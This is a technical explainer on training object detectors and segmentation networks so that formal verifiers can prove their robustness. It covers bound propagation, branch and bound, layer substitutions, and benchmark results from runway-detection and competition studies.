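# Training detection and segmentation networks to be verifiable

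## What a verifier must prove and why ordinary networks defeat it

Formally verifying a neural network means proving by calculation that its output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing a camera network on a million photographs does not establish what it will do on the next one. A proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, but only those in the set, and only for the stated property.

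The set, called the perturbation set, usually consists of one photograph and all its slightly altered versions. The number ε (epsilon) limits how large the alterations can be, but the set also depends on which kinds of alteration are allowed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets every pixel change independently by up to one grey level of an 8-bit image. A brightness change with the same limit shifts all the pixels together, so it gives a far smaller set.

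Researchers built most verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, for image classifiers, which assign a single label to a whole picture. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) later introduced robustness verification for segmentation networks in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) report in *IoUCert* that most earlier work on verifying object detectors handled simple models that output the four coordinates of one box.

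### The two networks and their properties

An object detector finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a coarse grid of features, and one or more heads use those features to predict what lies at each place in the grid. In the SSD and YOLO detectors that Brückner and colleagues study, the heads output class scores, a confidence score, and offsets to a fixed set of template boxes called anchors. A decoding step combines each offset with its anchor to compute a box's centre, width and height, and then its corners. Several anchors usually produce boxes for the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, deletes boxes that overlap a more confident one.

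A detection network can have thousands of output values even when its input image is tiny. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a simplified YOLOv2 that takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts 5 boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, which makes 845 candidate boxes and 21,125 output values.

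The usual measure of whether a box is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / (area(b) + area(g) − area(b ∩ g))

Two 10-by-10 boxes, one of them shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units of area and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. For an image with one object, whose true box is g and whose true class is c, the property to prove is then:

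for every x′ in the perturbation set, the detector outputs one box, its class is c with a score of at least τ_class, and IoU(box(x′), g) ≥ τ_IoU

The engineer picks the two thresholds. When an image contains several objects, boxes compete with each other, and Brückner and colleagues leave that case for future work.

A segmentation network labels every pixel, as road or pavement or pedestrian. Its last layer outputs one score per class for each pixel, and the pixel takes the class with the highest score. If pixel (i, j) has the label c on the original image, the property is:

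for every x′ in the perturbation set and every other class k, score(i, j, c) > score(i, j, k)

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses bounds on class scores to decide whether a pixel keeps its label c. The pixel keeps its label if the lowest possible score for c exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. If the range for c overlaps that of another class, the pixel's status is unknown.

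Verifying each pixel separately gives a somewhat pessimistic result for the whole image, because the perturbation that flips one pixel need not flip another. If a verifier proves that 90% of pixels keep their labels, the worst single perturbation leaves at least 90% of the labels unchanged, and perhaps a good deal more. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define the ideal measure as the lowest pixel accuracy that any one perturbation can produce, and say that computing it exactly is infeasible.

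Two figures summarise a network's performance. Clean accuracy is its performance on unperturbed test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the network gets right and that a verifier proves it still gets right under every perturbation in the set. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

The cheapest way to attempt a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. Write the possible inputs to a layer as a centre μ and a radius r, both of them vectors. For a linear layer Wx + b, a form that includes convolutions, the outputs lie within

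centre = Wμ + b, radius = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU, the function max(0, z), never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both limits, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

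A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what goes wrong. Let x1 = x2 = 0.5, let each move by up to 0.1, and let

y = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ 0.7. Before the ReLU, both neurons have centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so each lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and after the ReLU in [0, 0.2]. Subtracting both from 1 gives bounds of [0.6, 1.0] on y. The proof fails because 0.6 is below 0.7, even though the property holds. At least one of the two ReLUs always outputs zero, so y equals 1 − |x1 − x2|, and its true range is [0.8, 1.0].

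To reach 0.6, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 0.2 at once. Interval arithmetic keeps the range of each neuron but discards the relations between neurons, which causes all of the error here. The error compounds in a deep network. Each output of a 3-by-3 convolution over 64 channels sums 576 products. If the weights average 0.05 in size, about what standard initialisation gives, the radius grows 29-fold in that layer. Even though ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, five such layers would turn a radius of 1/255 into one above 2,000. The real outputs move far less, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

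Linear relaxation recovers part of what intervals lose. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the verifier can carry formulas in the inputs through the network instead of bare numbers. For a neuron whose input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

with any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1 for both neurons. Putting it into the formula for y gives

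y ≥ 1 − [0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1] − [0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.1] = 0.8

The inputs cancel, the bound is exact, and the proof succeeds, partly because the example happens to be symmetrical. But at z = 0 the upper line sits 0.1 above the true ReLU, so the relaxation still allows y = 0.8 at the original point, where the network outputs 1. That slack would carry into any further layers. CROWN substitutes such lines backwards from the output to the input, and its successor α-CROWN also tunes their slopes to tighten the bound.

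Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign over the perturbation set, need this treatment, and the slack comes from them. If the input stays positive over the whole set, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and if it stays negative, the neuron outputs zero, so one linear formula is exact in either case. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU, separates the inputs that switch it on from those that switch it off, and computes new bounds for each case. It repeats this until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample. In the example, the case x1 ≥ x2 makes y equal to 1 − (x1 − x2), which is at least 0.8, and the other case gives the same bound by symmetry.

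Two cases suffice there because fixing one neuron fixes the other. Without such a link, two unstable neurons have four on-off patterns, and n have 2ⁿ. Thirty have more than a billion, and the largest CIFAR-10 classifier that Gowal and colleagues trained has 230,000 hidden units. A verifier rarely has to check every pattern, since one good bound can settle many at once. But the exact problem is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Splitting the range of the inputs instead works well when the perturbation set has few dimensions, but an image in which every pixel varies independently has thousands.

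Bound propagation without splitting is an incomplete method. It returns "proved" or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean either that the property is false or that the bounds were too loose to prove it. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, but it also returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit first.

The competition's YOLO benchmark shows how much the splitting matters. A baseline tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation with no branching, proved 8 of the 72 cases. The best branch-and-bound tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 66. Verifying detectors is therefore feasible, though this one was helped a great deal by a much smaller backbone than the original, training against attacks, and a penalty on the size of the weights. Its property is also weaker than the one above, requiring only that at least one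 box still predict the object with enough confidence. Brückner and colleagues object that such queries do not assess the whole detection pipeline.

Their experiments include the IoU threshold. They tested an SSD with 11.3 million parameters, after replacing some layers with ones that are easier to bound, and varied the brightness of 50 images that the network handled correctly. At ε = 0.1, on a brightness scale that they run from 0.01 to 1.0, they proved 40 images robust and found counterexamples for the other 10, at an average of 731 seconds per image. For the much smaller YOLOv2, they proved 47 images robust, at an average of 24 seconds per image. These architectures are realistic, but a brightness shift has only one degree of freedom, so we can infer little from these results about the same networks when every pixel can change independently.

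Loose bounds cause a problem in detection that they don't cause in classification. Suppose one box has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. Either could be the final output, so the verifier has to prove the property for both. Looser bounds leave more candidate boxes, and the verifier must also bound the IoU of each. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) compute these IoU bounds with intervals in *Verification for Object Detection*.

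Segmentation is even harder to verify because each pixel has its own property to prove, and a 1,024-by-1,024 street scene has more than a million pixels. Massena and colleagues judge that formal methods either fail to scale to networks for high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful, and they note that the segmentation networks in verification competitions have had fewer than a million parameters. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, state that high-dimensional segmentation networks cannot be verified exactly. For these networks, their tool falls back on sampling, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

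### Robust, verifiable and accurate are three different things

A verifier can fail on an ordinary network because the property it is meant to prove is false. Gowal and colleagues attacked a conventionally trained classifier on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, using perturbations of up to ε = 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on pixel values from 0 to 1. The error rate rose to 100%, so even a perfect verifier could not have proved the network robust.

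The more awkward failure is a network that seems robust but has no proof of robustness. The same paper compares three ways of training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1 in the same norm and pixel scale. Adversarial training trains the network on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Certified training, here with IBP, minimises a loss computed from bounds on the worst-case output.

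| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | no useful bound |
| Adversarial | 99.41% | 98.66% | no useful bound |
| Certified (IBP) | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |

The adversarially trained network does best both on clean digits and under attack, yet a complete solver given ten minutes per image proved nothing useful about it. This is plausibly because adversarial training acts on the outputs for particular altered images and does not directly reduce the radius |W| r or the number of unstable neurons. The attack column gives only an upper limit on true robustness, because an attack can miss errors that exist. Gowal and colleagues show an "eight" for which 200 attack steps with 10 restarts found no error, but exhaustive search found an altered version that the network classified as a "two".

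One could still suspect that the unprovable network is secretly fragile. A benchmark called ReluSplitter removes that escape. It takes a network and a property and builds a second network that computes the same function, but with stable neurons made unstable so that the proof becomes harder. The identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

shows how this is possible (it is an illustration, not necessarily the tool's own recipe). If z ranges from 1 to 3 and c is 2, the right-hand side contains two unstable ReLUs where the left-hand side has none. Both networks give the same answer on every input, so they are equally accurate and equally robust. They differ only in how easily a verifier gets through them. The term verification-friendly refers to this last quality alone: a verifier reaches an answer faster, or more often.

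A network can also be robust and easy to verify without being accurate. A classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust and trivial to verify, but on the thousand classes of ImageNet it is wrong 99.9% of the time. Real networks show a milder version of this conflict. Ladner and colleagues report on two CIFAR-10 classifiers with certified training, one wider than the other, at ε = 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm with pixels from 0 to 1. The wider network has higher clean accuracy (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). The verifier hit its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the wider network's cases and 6.58% of the narrower one's. Depending on how many of those unresolved cases are robust, the true robust share is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network is certainly harder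 to verify, but because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from the figures whether it is less robust.

For an engineer who needs all three qualities, the way the bounds are calculated suggests choosing the layers first, then the network's size, and then the training method. The layers come first because every operation that can't be bounded tightly adds slack wherever it occurs. Width, depth and image resolution then determine how many neurons could be unstable and how many layers the slack compounds through. The training method shapes the weights within that structure, through worst-case bounds, a penalty on unstable neurons, or a cap on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. Once the network is fixed, the engineer can compare its proofs, running time and clean accuracy with those of an ordinarily trained counterpart, and only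 then decide whether the lost accuracy is acceptable in a vehicle.

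## Replacing layers that are hard to bound

Most of the arithmetic in a detector or a segmentation network is convolution. Convolution is linear, so linear relaxation propagates bounds through it without adding error. The bounds loosen at the pooling layers, the activations, the functions that turn raw outputs into boxes and scores, and the removal of duplicate boxes. Most of these can be replaced with operations that are easier to bound and compute the same result or a close approximation.

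### Normalisation and upsampling

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output, which keeps training steady. During training it uses the mean m and variance v of the current batch of images. After training both are fixed numbers, and the layer computes

y = s(x − m) + β, with s = γ / √(v + δ)

where γ and β are learned and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If x is the output Wz + b of a convolution, the two layers together compute

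y = (sW)z + s(b − m) + β

which is a single convolution with new weights. Folding the layers together saves the verifier a step but doesn't tighten the bounds, because the radius grows by a factor of |s| either way. That factor can be large. A channel with γ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 multiplies every radius by about 10.

Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, is harder to bound because it computes the mean and variance from the input it is normalising. The network therefore has to divide by a quantity that varies over the perturbation set. Ladner and colleagues report that the vision transformers in the VNN-COMP competition use batch normalisation instead.

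A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, y = x + f(x). Linear relaxation bounds both terms as linear functions of x before adding them, whereas interval arithmetic ignores their shared dependence on x. If f(x) = −0.5x, the true radius of y is half that of x, but interval arithmetic gives 1.5 times that of x. This is a reason to use linear relaxation on residual networks, not to remove the connections.

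Segmentation networks shrink the image to a coarse grid of features and then upsample to full resolution. Max unpooling is a nonlinear way to upsample, because it puts each value back at the position an earlier max-pooling layer took it from, and that position depends on the input. Transposed convolution or bilinear interpolation can replace it, and both are linear. A transposed convolution spreads each coarse value over several output pixels with learned weights, while bilinear interpolation uses fixed ones. Bilinear interpolation is safer for interval bounds because its weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so no output radius can exceed the largest input radius. A transposed convolution whose learned weights have mixed signs can produce a larger radius.

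Some segmentation networks avoid much of the shrinking by using dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the kernel's weights so that a small kernel covers a wide area. *Understanding Convolution for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) explains that this removes the need to downsample by max pooling, but that the gaps cause an artefact known as gridding. A dilated convolution is linear and therefore easy to bound, but keeping the resolution high leaves more activations to bound after it. A layer at full resolution has 64 times as many neurons as it would if it were shrunk eightfold in each direction with the same number of channels, and each of them can be unstable.

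### Max pooling

Max pooling replaces each small window of a feature map, usually 2 by 2, with its largest value. For two values,

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

so finding the largest of four takes three ReLU-type decisions. If the pooling follows a ReLU layer, each window already contains four ReLUs, and pooling raises the number of possible case splits by 75%. Pooling a 64-by-64 map with 16 channels adds up to 49,152 decisions. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) groups max pooling with ReLU as piecewise linear, which means that branch and bound can still settle it exactly, given enough time.

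Interval propagation has no particular difficulty with max pooling. It takes the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit in the window, and the result is no wider than the widest input. Linear relaxation is where the bounds loosen. Suppose that a and b vary independently between 0 and 1. Then a − b lies in [−1, 1], and the upper line for the ReLU gives

max(a, b) ≤ (a + b + 1) / 2

At a = b = 1, this relaxation allows a value of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Average pooling would compute (a + b) / 2, which needs no relaxation.

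Other ways of representing max pooling have the same problem. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes a method that represents a set of images as a centre image plus a weighted sum of variations, with linear limits on the weights. To treat max pooling exactly, the method splits the set according to which pixel in each window is largest, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. The approximate version adds a variable for each window where more than one pixel could be the largest. *CAPM* (2024) reports that three established verifiers, DeepZ, DeepPoly and PRIMA, proved only 1%, 25% and 26% robustness on a small max-pooling network for CIFAR-10 under a slight perturbation. Its method matches the best of them in much less time. These percentages don't show how much of the failure is due to pooling, because the network itself may not be robust.

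Brückner and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector with two prediction heads, one with max pooling and the other with average pooling. The task was to find runways in 64-by-64 images from LARD, a dataset of synthetic landing approaches made from Google Earth imagery. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which summarises over all confidence thresholds how many detections are correct and how many objects the detector finds. Counting a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, the mAP was 86.88% with max pooling and 86.59% with average pooling. Averaged over stricter IoU thresholds up to 0.95, it was 41.67% and 40.90%. The loss of precision is small on either measure, although the best max-pooling model trained for 800 epochs and the best average-pooling model for 400.

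The effect on verification was much larger. Each cell below gives the number of images, out of 50 that the network handled correctly, that were proved robust, were refuted by a counterexample, and timed out, followed by the mean time per image. The time limit was 1,800 seconds. For each type of perturbation, ε ranges from 0.01 to 1.0, but the same value may not be equally severe across types. The blur simulates motion at an angle of 0°.

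| Pooling and perturbation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, brightness | 50 / 0 / 0, 20 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 56 s | 47 / 3 / 0, 90 s | 28 / 22 / 0, 104 s |
| Max, brightness | 41 / 0 / 9, 970 s | 15 / 2 / 33, 1,602 s | 0 / 5 / 45, 1,620 s | 0 / 23 / 27, 975 s |
| Average, contrast | 50 / 0 / 0, 16 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 39 s | 49 / 1 / 0, 59 s | 0 / 50 / 0, 44 s |
| Max, contrast | 30 / 0 / 20, 1,229 s | 6 / 0 / 44, 1,751 s | 0 / 1 / 49, 1,764 s | 0 / 45 / 5, 183 s |
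| Average, blur | 50 / 0 / 0, 4 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 17 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 32 s | 45 / 5 / 0, 91 s |
| Max, blur | 50 / 0 / 0, 110 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 347 s | 49 / 0 / 1, 637 s | 29 / 1 / 20, 1,454 s |

At ε = 0.1, the max-pooling network took 29 to 78 times as long, and the true difference is larger because the time limit cut some runs short. The counts do not show that this network is less robust. At a brightness ε of 0.3, 33 of its images were never resolved, so 15 to 48 could be robust.

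A strided convolution, which skips positions, can shrink the feature map using learned weights and is also linear. If max pooling has to stay, it can go before the ReLU. Both orders compute the same function because ReLU is non-decreasing, but with pooling first, each window needs at most four decisions instead of seven.

### Leaky and parametric ReLU

YOLOv3 uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. For an input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, a verifier can enclose it between the lines

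α̃z ≤ LeakyReLU(z) ≤ [(u − αl)z − (1 − α)lu] / (u − l)

where the lower slope α̃ can be anything from α to 1. Brückner and colleagues prove that the enclosed area is smallest with α̃ = α if u is less than |l|, and with α̃ = 1 otherwise. The choice matters. With α = 0.1 and inputs from −2 to 5, a verifier that always uses the slope α encloses an area of 15.75, and the better slope reduces it to 6.3.

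Leaky ReLU has only a slight advantage over ReLU. The triangle between the function and its upper line has an area of (1 − α)|l|u / 2, so a slope of α = 0.1 makes it 10% smaller than ReLU's, but the number of neurons that may need splitting does not change. With interval bounds, leaky ReLU is a little worse. It turns [−r, r] into [−0.1r, r], where ReLU gives [0, r]. A neuron that stays negative also passes on a tenth of its radius, while with ReLU it passes on none. Plain ReLU therefore looks preferable for a network to be trained with IBP.

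Parametric ReLU makes the slope a learned value. By the triangle formula, a slope near 1 leaves almost nothing to relax, but it also makes the neuron almost linear and so less useful. *Verification-friendly Networks* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) adds a training penalty that pushes the slopes towards values that reduce the verifier's relaxation error, while the ordinary loss keeps the network accurate. With a verifier that carries linear formulas through the network, the penalty reduced verification overhead about tenfold and timeouts by 30% to 100%, without compromising accuracy. Combined with adversarial training, it improved certified robustness by up to 36% compared with adversarial training of plain ReLU networks.

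Those baselines did not use certified training, which has since become the harder baseline to beat. In an interview with their research group at Imperial College London, SAIL (2023), Henriksen and Leofante said their next question was how the two approaches relate. Parametric slopes also reduce the slack in each unstable neuron, but they may not reduce the number of unstable neurons, which instability penalties are meant to lower.

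### Sigmoid, exponential and softmax in the heads

A detection head ends in curved functions. YOLOv2 computes a box's width from a raw output o as

w = p · eᵒ · s

where p is the width of the anchor and s the size of a grid cell in pixels. It places the box's centre with a sigmoid, σ(o) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵒ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The YOLOv3 models that Brückner and colleagues trained use

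w = (2σ(o))² · p · s

Both widths increase with o, so the end points of an interval for o give the exact interval for w. A verifier that encloses these curves between straight lines needlessly loosens its bounds. The paper avoids this by bounding the IoU directly from the intervals of the raw outputs.

The decoding function still affects how much a loose interval on o widens the range of possible box widths. If an anchor is 20 pixels wide and the verifier can only bound o between −2 and 2, the exponential allows widths from 2.7 to 148 pixels. The squared sigmoid allows 1.1 to 62 pixels, and its output can never exceed four times the anchor's width. A bounded function is therefore the better choice for a new detector.

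For scores, the curves can often be removed from the proof altogether. The sigmoid is increasing, so requiring σ(o) ≥ 0.15 is the same as requiring o ≥ −1.73, and the verifier can test the raw output against that number. Softmax, which turns a list of class scores into probabilities, never changes which class ranks first, so a segmentation proof can compare the raw scores as well. If a detector must reach a class probability of at least τ, the condition is

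1 / (1 + Σ exp(score(k) − score(c))) ≥ τ

with the sum running over all classes k other than c. The verifier then needs only upper bounds on the differences between scores. It should bound each difference as one linear formula, because any variation that the two scores share cancels out.

### Removing duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes, is a procedure rather than a layer. The input determines how many boxes remain and which ones, and some verifiers cannot represent this. Ladner and colleagues mention that one entrant, Agate, does not support operations whose output shape depends on the input.

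Brückner and colleagues replace the suppression procedure with a simpler rule that outputs the most confident box above a threshold. They argue that any sensible suppression method keeps this box, so if an image has one object and the original method returns a single correct box, the simpler rule returns the same one. But their case analysis also shows that the simpler rule can be correct when the original is not, because it discards a spurious second box that the original would return. A proof about the simplified detector therefore does not rule out spurious boxes in the original, and the vehicle would have to run the simplified version. This is possible when approaching a single runway, but not on a street with several cars.

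### Attention and what verifiers support

Attention, the central operation of transformers, lets every patch of an image draw on every other. Each patch produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The output for one patch is an average of all the value vectors, weighted by a softmax over the products of its query with every key. Both the query and the key vary over the perturbation set, which makes their product hard to bound tightly. Even for a single number z in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic places z · z in [−1, 1], although the true range is [0, 1]. The softmax can't be removed, because later layers use its values.

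Attention has no close substitute, so the practical course is to build the network from convolutions. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and reach clean accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21% on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network with certified training in the same competition reaches 83.54%. According to Brückner and colleagues, newer YOLO versions contain attention layers or anchor-free heads, which remain very difficult for current verifiers.

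Support for the other layers is now broad. Tumlin and colleagues released NNV3 in September 2026, and the layers they list for it are convolution (including transposed and dilated), batch normalisation, average and max pooling, max unpooling, ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but not attention. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, which came first and third in the competition, also accept transformers. Bright, a newer tool, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. An engineer should check which layers the intended verifier supports before settling on an architecture.

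A verifier can accept a layer and still not finish a proof. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV3's sampling mode to test three of the 72 properties for the competition's simplified YOLOv2, with pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the pixel range. Each property took about two minutes. The result holds with 99.9% confidence for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, so rare failures that a proof would rule out are still possible.

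### Complete detectors with the easier layers

The largest networks that Brückner and colleagues verified are an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and a YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million. Both take runway images of 128 by 128 pixels and use average pooling instead of max pooling. The YOLOv3-tiny reaches an mAP of 98.78% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For the SSD, the paper describes the effect of the pooling change on precision as mild but gives no figures. The cells have the same format as before, again with 50 correctly handled images per network.

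| Detector and perturbation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness | 40 / 10 / 0, 731 s | 9 / 41 / 0, 458 s | 0 / 47 / 3, 222 s | 0 / 50 / 0, 6 s |
| SSD, contrast | 42 / 8 / 0, 359 s | 30 / 20 / 0, 886 s | 14 / 36 / 0, 743 s | 0 / 50 / 0, 4 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, brightness | 50 / 0 / 0, 191 s | 42 / 8 / 0, 381 s | 40 / 10 / 0, 593 s | 12 / 38 / 0, 304 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, contrast | 50 / 0 / 0, 168 s | 43 / 7 / 0, 350 s | 40 / 10 / 0, 429 s | 0 / 50 / 0, 136 s |
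| YOLOv3-tiny, blur | 50 / 0 / 0, 11 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 75 s | 50 / 0 / 0, 153 s | 49 / 1 / 0, 433 s |

Blur at three other angles gave similar results for YOLOv3-tiny, with robustness proved for 44 to 48 images at ε = 1.0 and no timeouts. The verifier almost always reached an answer, and when it did not prove robustness, it usually found a real counterexample. Long running times came from the time spent on each case, not from the number of cases. For the SSD at a brightness ε of 0.1, the search examined 2,027 cases over all 50 images, or about 40 per image, at roughly 18 seconds per case.

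So few cases were enough because contrast and blur at a fixed angle, like brightness, each depend on a single number. If every colour value of a 128-by-128 image could vary freely, there would be 49,152 numbers, and none of these networks had certified or even adversarial training to keep the bounds tight. The proofs and the measured advantage of average pooling therefore do not carry over to free per-pixel noise. The closest evidence on such noise is still the competition's YOLOv2, which is much smaller and was checked for a weaker property.

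The sample is also narrow. Every image shows one runway, and detectors could lose more precision on street scenes with small, overlapping objects of many classes, because average pooling blurs fine detail. Even 50 proofs out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of about 6% among similar images. The counts aren't certified accuracies, because they leave out the images that the detectors got wrong. Independent replication would also be useful because four of the five researchers work at Safe Intelligence, a company that specialises in verifying neural networks, and the fifth was an intern there. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of robust detectors published four months later, describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models and datasets.

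## Limiting receptive field, depth and image size

Replacing layers that are hard to verify tightens each step of a proof but doesn't change the proof's size. That depends on how much of the image each output uses, how many layers are between the image and the output, and how many pixels the image has. An engineer can reduce all three, but doing so removes information that the network could have used.

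### How much of the image one output depends on

The receptive field of an output is the part of the input image that can influence it. For a stack of convolutions, its width in pixels is

R = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · d_l · (s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_(l−1))

where the sum runs over the layers l, k_l is the width of a layer's kernel, d_l is its dilation (the spacing between its weights, or 1 if there are no gaps), and the bracket multiplies the strides of all earlier layers. Three 3-by-3 layers at stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, so each output depends on 7 by 7 pixels, or 147 colour values. Five such layers give 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 values. A whole 1,024-by-1,024 image has about 3.1 million. Strides enlarge the field quickly: if the first two of the five layers have stride 2, it grows to 31 by 31. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a field of 483 by 483 for ResNet-50, a standard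 backbone, which is larger than the 224-by-224 images it usually classifies.

A proof about one output only has to cover the part of the network that feeds it. Suppose the three-layer network has 16 channels in each hidden layer. The scores for one pixel depend on 3 by 3 positions in the second layer and 5 by 5 in the first, which makes 144 + 400 = 544 ReLUs. Over a 1,024-by-1,024 image, the same network has 33.6 million ReLUs. Cropping the image to the receptive field reduces the computation but doesn't tighten the bound, because the discarded neurons never affected it. Proving all of the image's million pixels at one second each would still take 12 days on one machine.

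Some layers remove this advantage. Pyramid pooling, common in segmentation networks, averages features over large regions, up to the whole image, and passes the averages back to every pixel. Each output then depends on the whole image, as it does with attention. In a detector, each raw box may have a limited receptive field, but the last step compares boxes from across the image, so a proof about the final output has to bound all the boxes.

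### Patches, shared budgets and per-pixel noise

How much a small receptive field helps depends on what can happen to the image. It helps most against an adversarial patch, a small region such as a sticker in which an attacker can set the pixels to anything. Outputs whose receptive fields miss the patch cannot change, and proving this takes no bounds at all. If the patch is p pixels wide, the field is r pixels wide and neighbouring outputs lie s pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

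⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

outputs in each direction. Take a 32-pixel patch and a segmentation network with an 11-pixel field and one output per pixel. The patch can reach 42 by 42 labels, or 0.2% of a 1,024-by-1,024 image. With a 483-pixel field it can reach 514 by 514, or 25%. The influence of a pixel usually fades towards the edge of the field, so real attacks change fewer labels, but a proof has to count every output that could change. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 defences, list certificates that exploit this fading as an open question.

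An ℓ2 limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image, helps in a different way, because changes in separate places count toward the same limit. Suppose that flipping one label takes a change of size 0.3, and flipping a distant label with a separate receptive field takes 0.4. Flipping both takes √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. At ε = 0.45, an attacker can flip either label but not both. Verifying the labels one at a time therefore proves neither, but verifying them jointly proves that at least one stays unchanged.

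Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, tested this idea with randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and gives a high-probability guarantee. They forced a U-Net, a common segmentation network, to label each quarter of an image without access to the other three. On 100 everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, accounting for the shared budget left mIoU unchanged and raised the average certified radius by up to 22.4 percentage points, in the paper's units. For an ordinary U-Net, most of the advantage disappeared once the competing method could use as many noisy images. An ordinary U-Net's outputs depend mainly on nearby pixels, but not strictly enough to justify the extra sampling.

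Under per-pixel (ℓ∞) noise, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The bounds depend on the sum of the weights' absolute values, not on the area the weights cover. An average over 121 pixels has a radius of ε, while the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a radius of 2ε. The five convolutional layers that earlier turned a radius of 1/255 into one above 2,000 have a receptive field of just 11 by 11 pixels. Against this kind of noise, a small receptive field mainly reduces computing time, and the number of layers has more effect on the bounds.

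### Depth and width

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure how loose interval bounds are by dividing the true radius of an output by the radius that IBP computes. They call this ratio tightness. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and 0.01 means that its bounds are 100 times too wide. For a network of linear layers with no ReLUs, the two radii are

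true radius = |W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1| ε, IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W_2| |W_1| ε

Positive and negative products can cancel in the first formula but not in the second. If the weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, as they are at the start of training, two layers with d neurons between them have a tightness of

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π / 2d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The reason is that a sum of d terms with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their sizes grows like d. With 500 neurons, the tightness is 0.056, so the bounds are 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the width halves the tightness.

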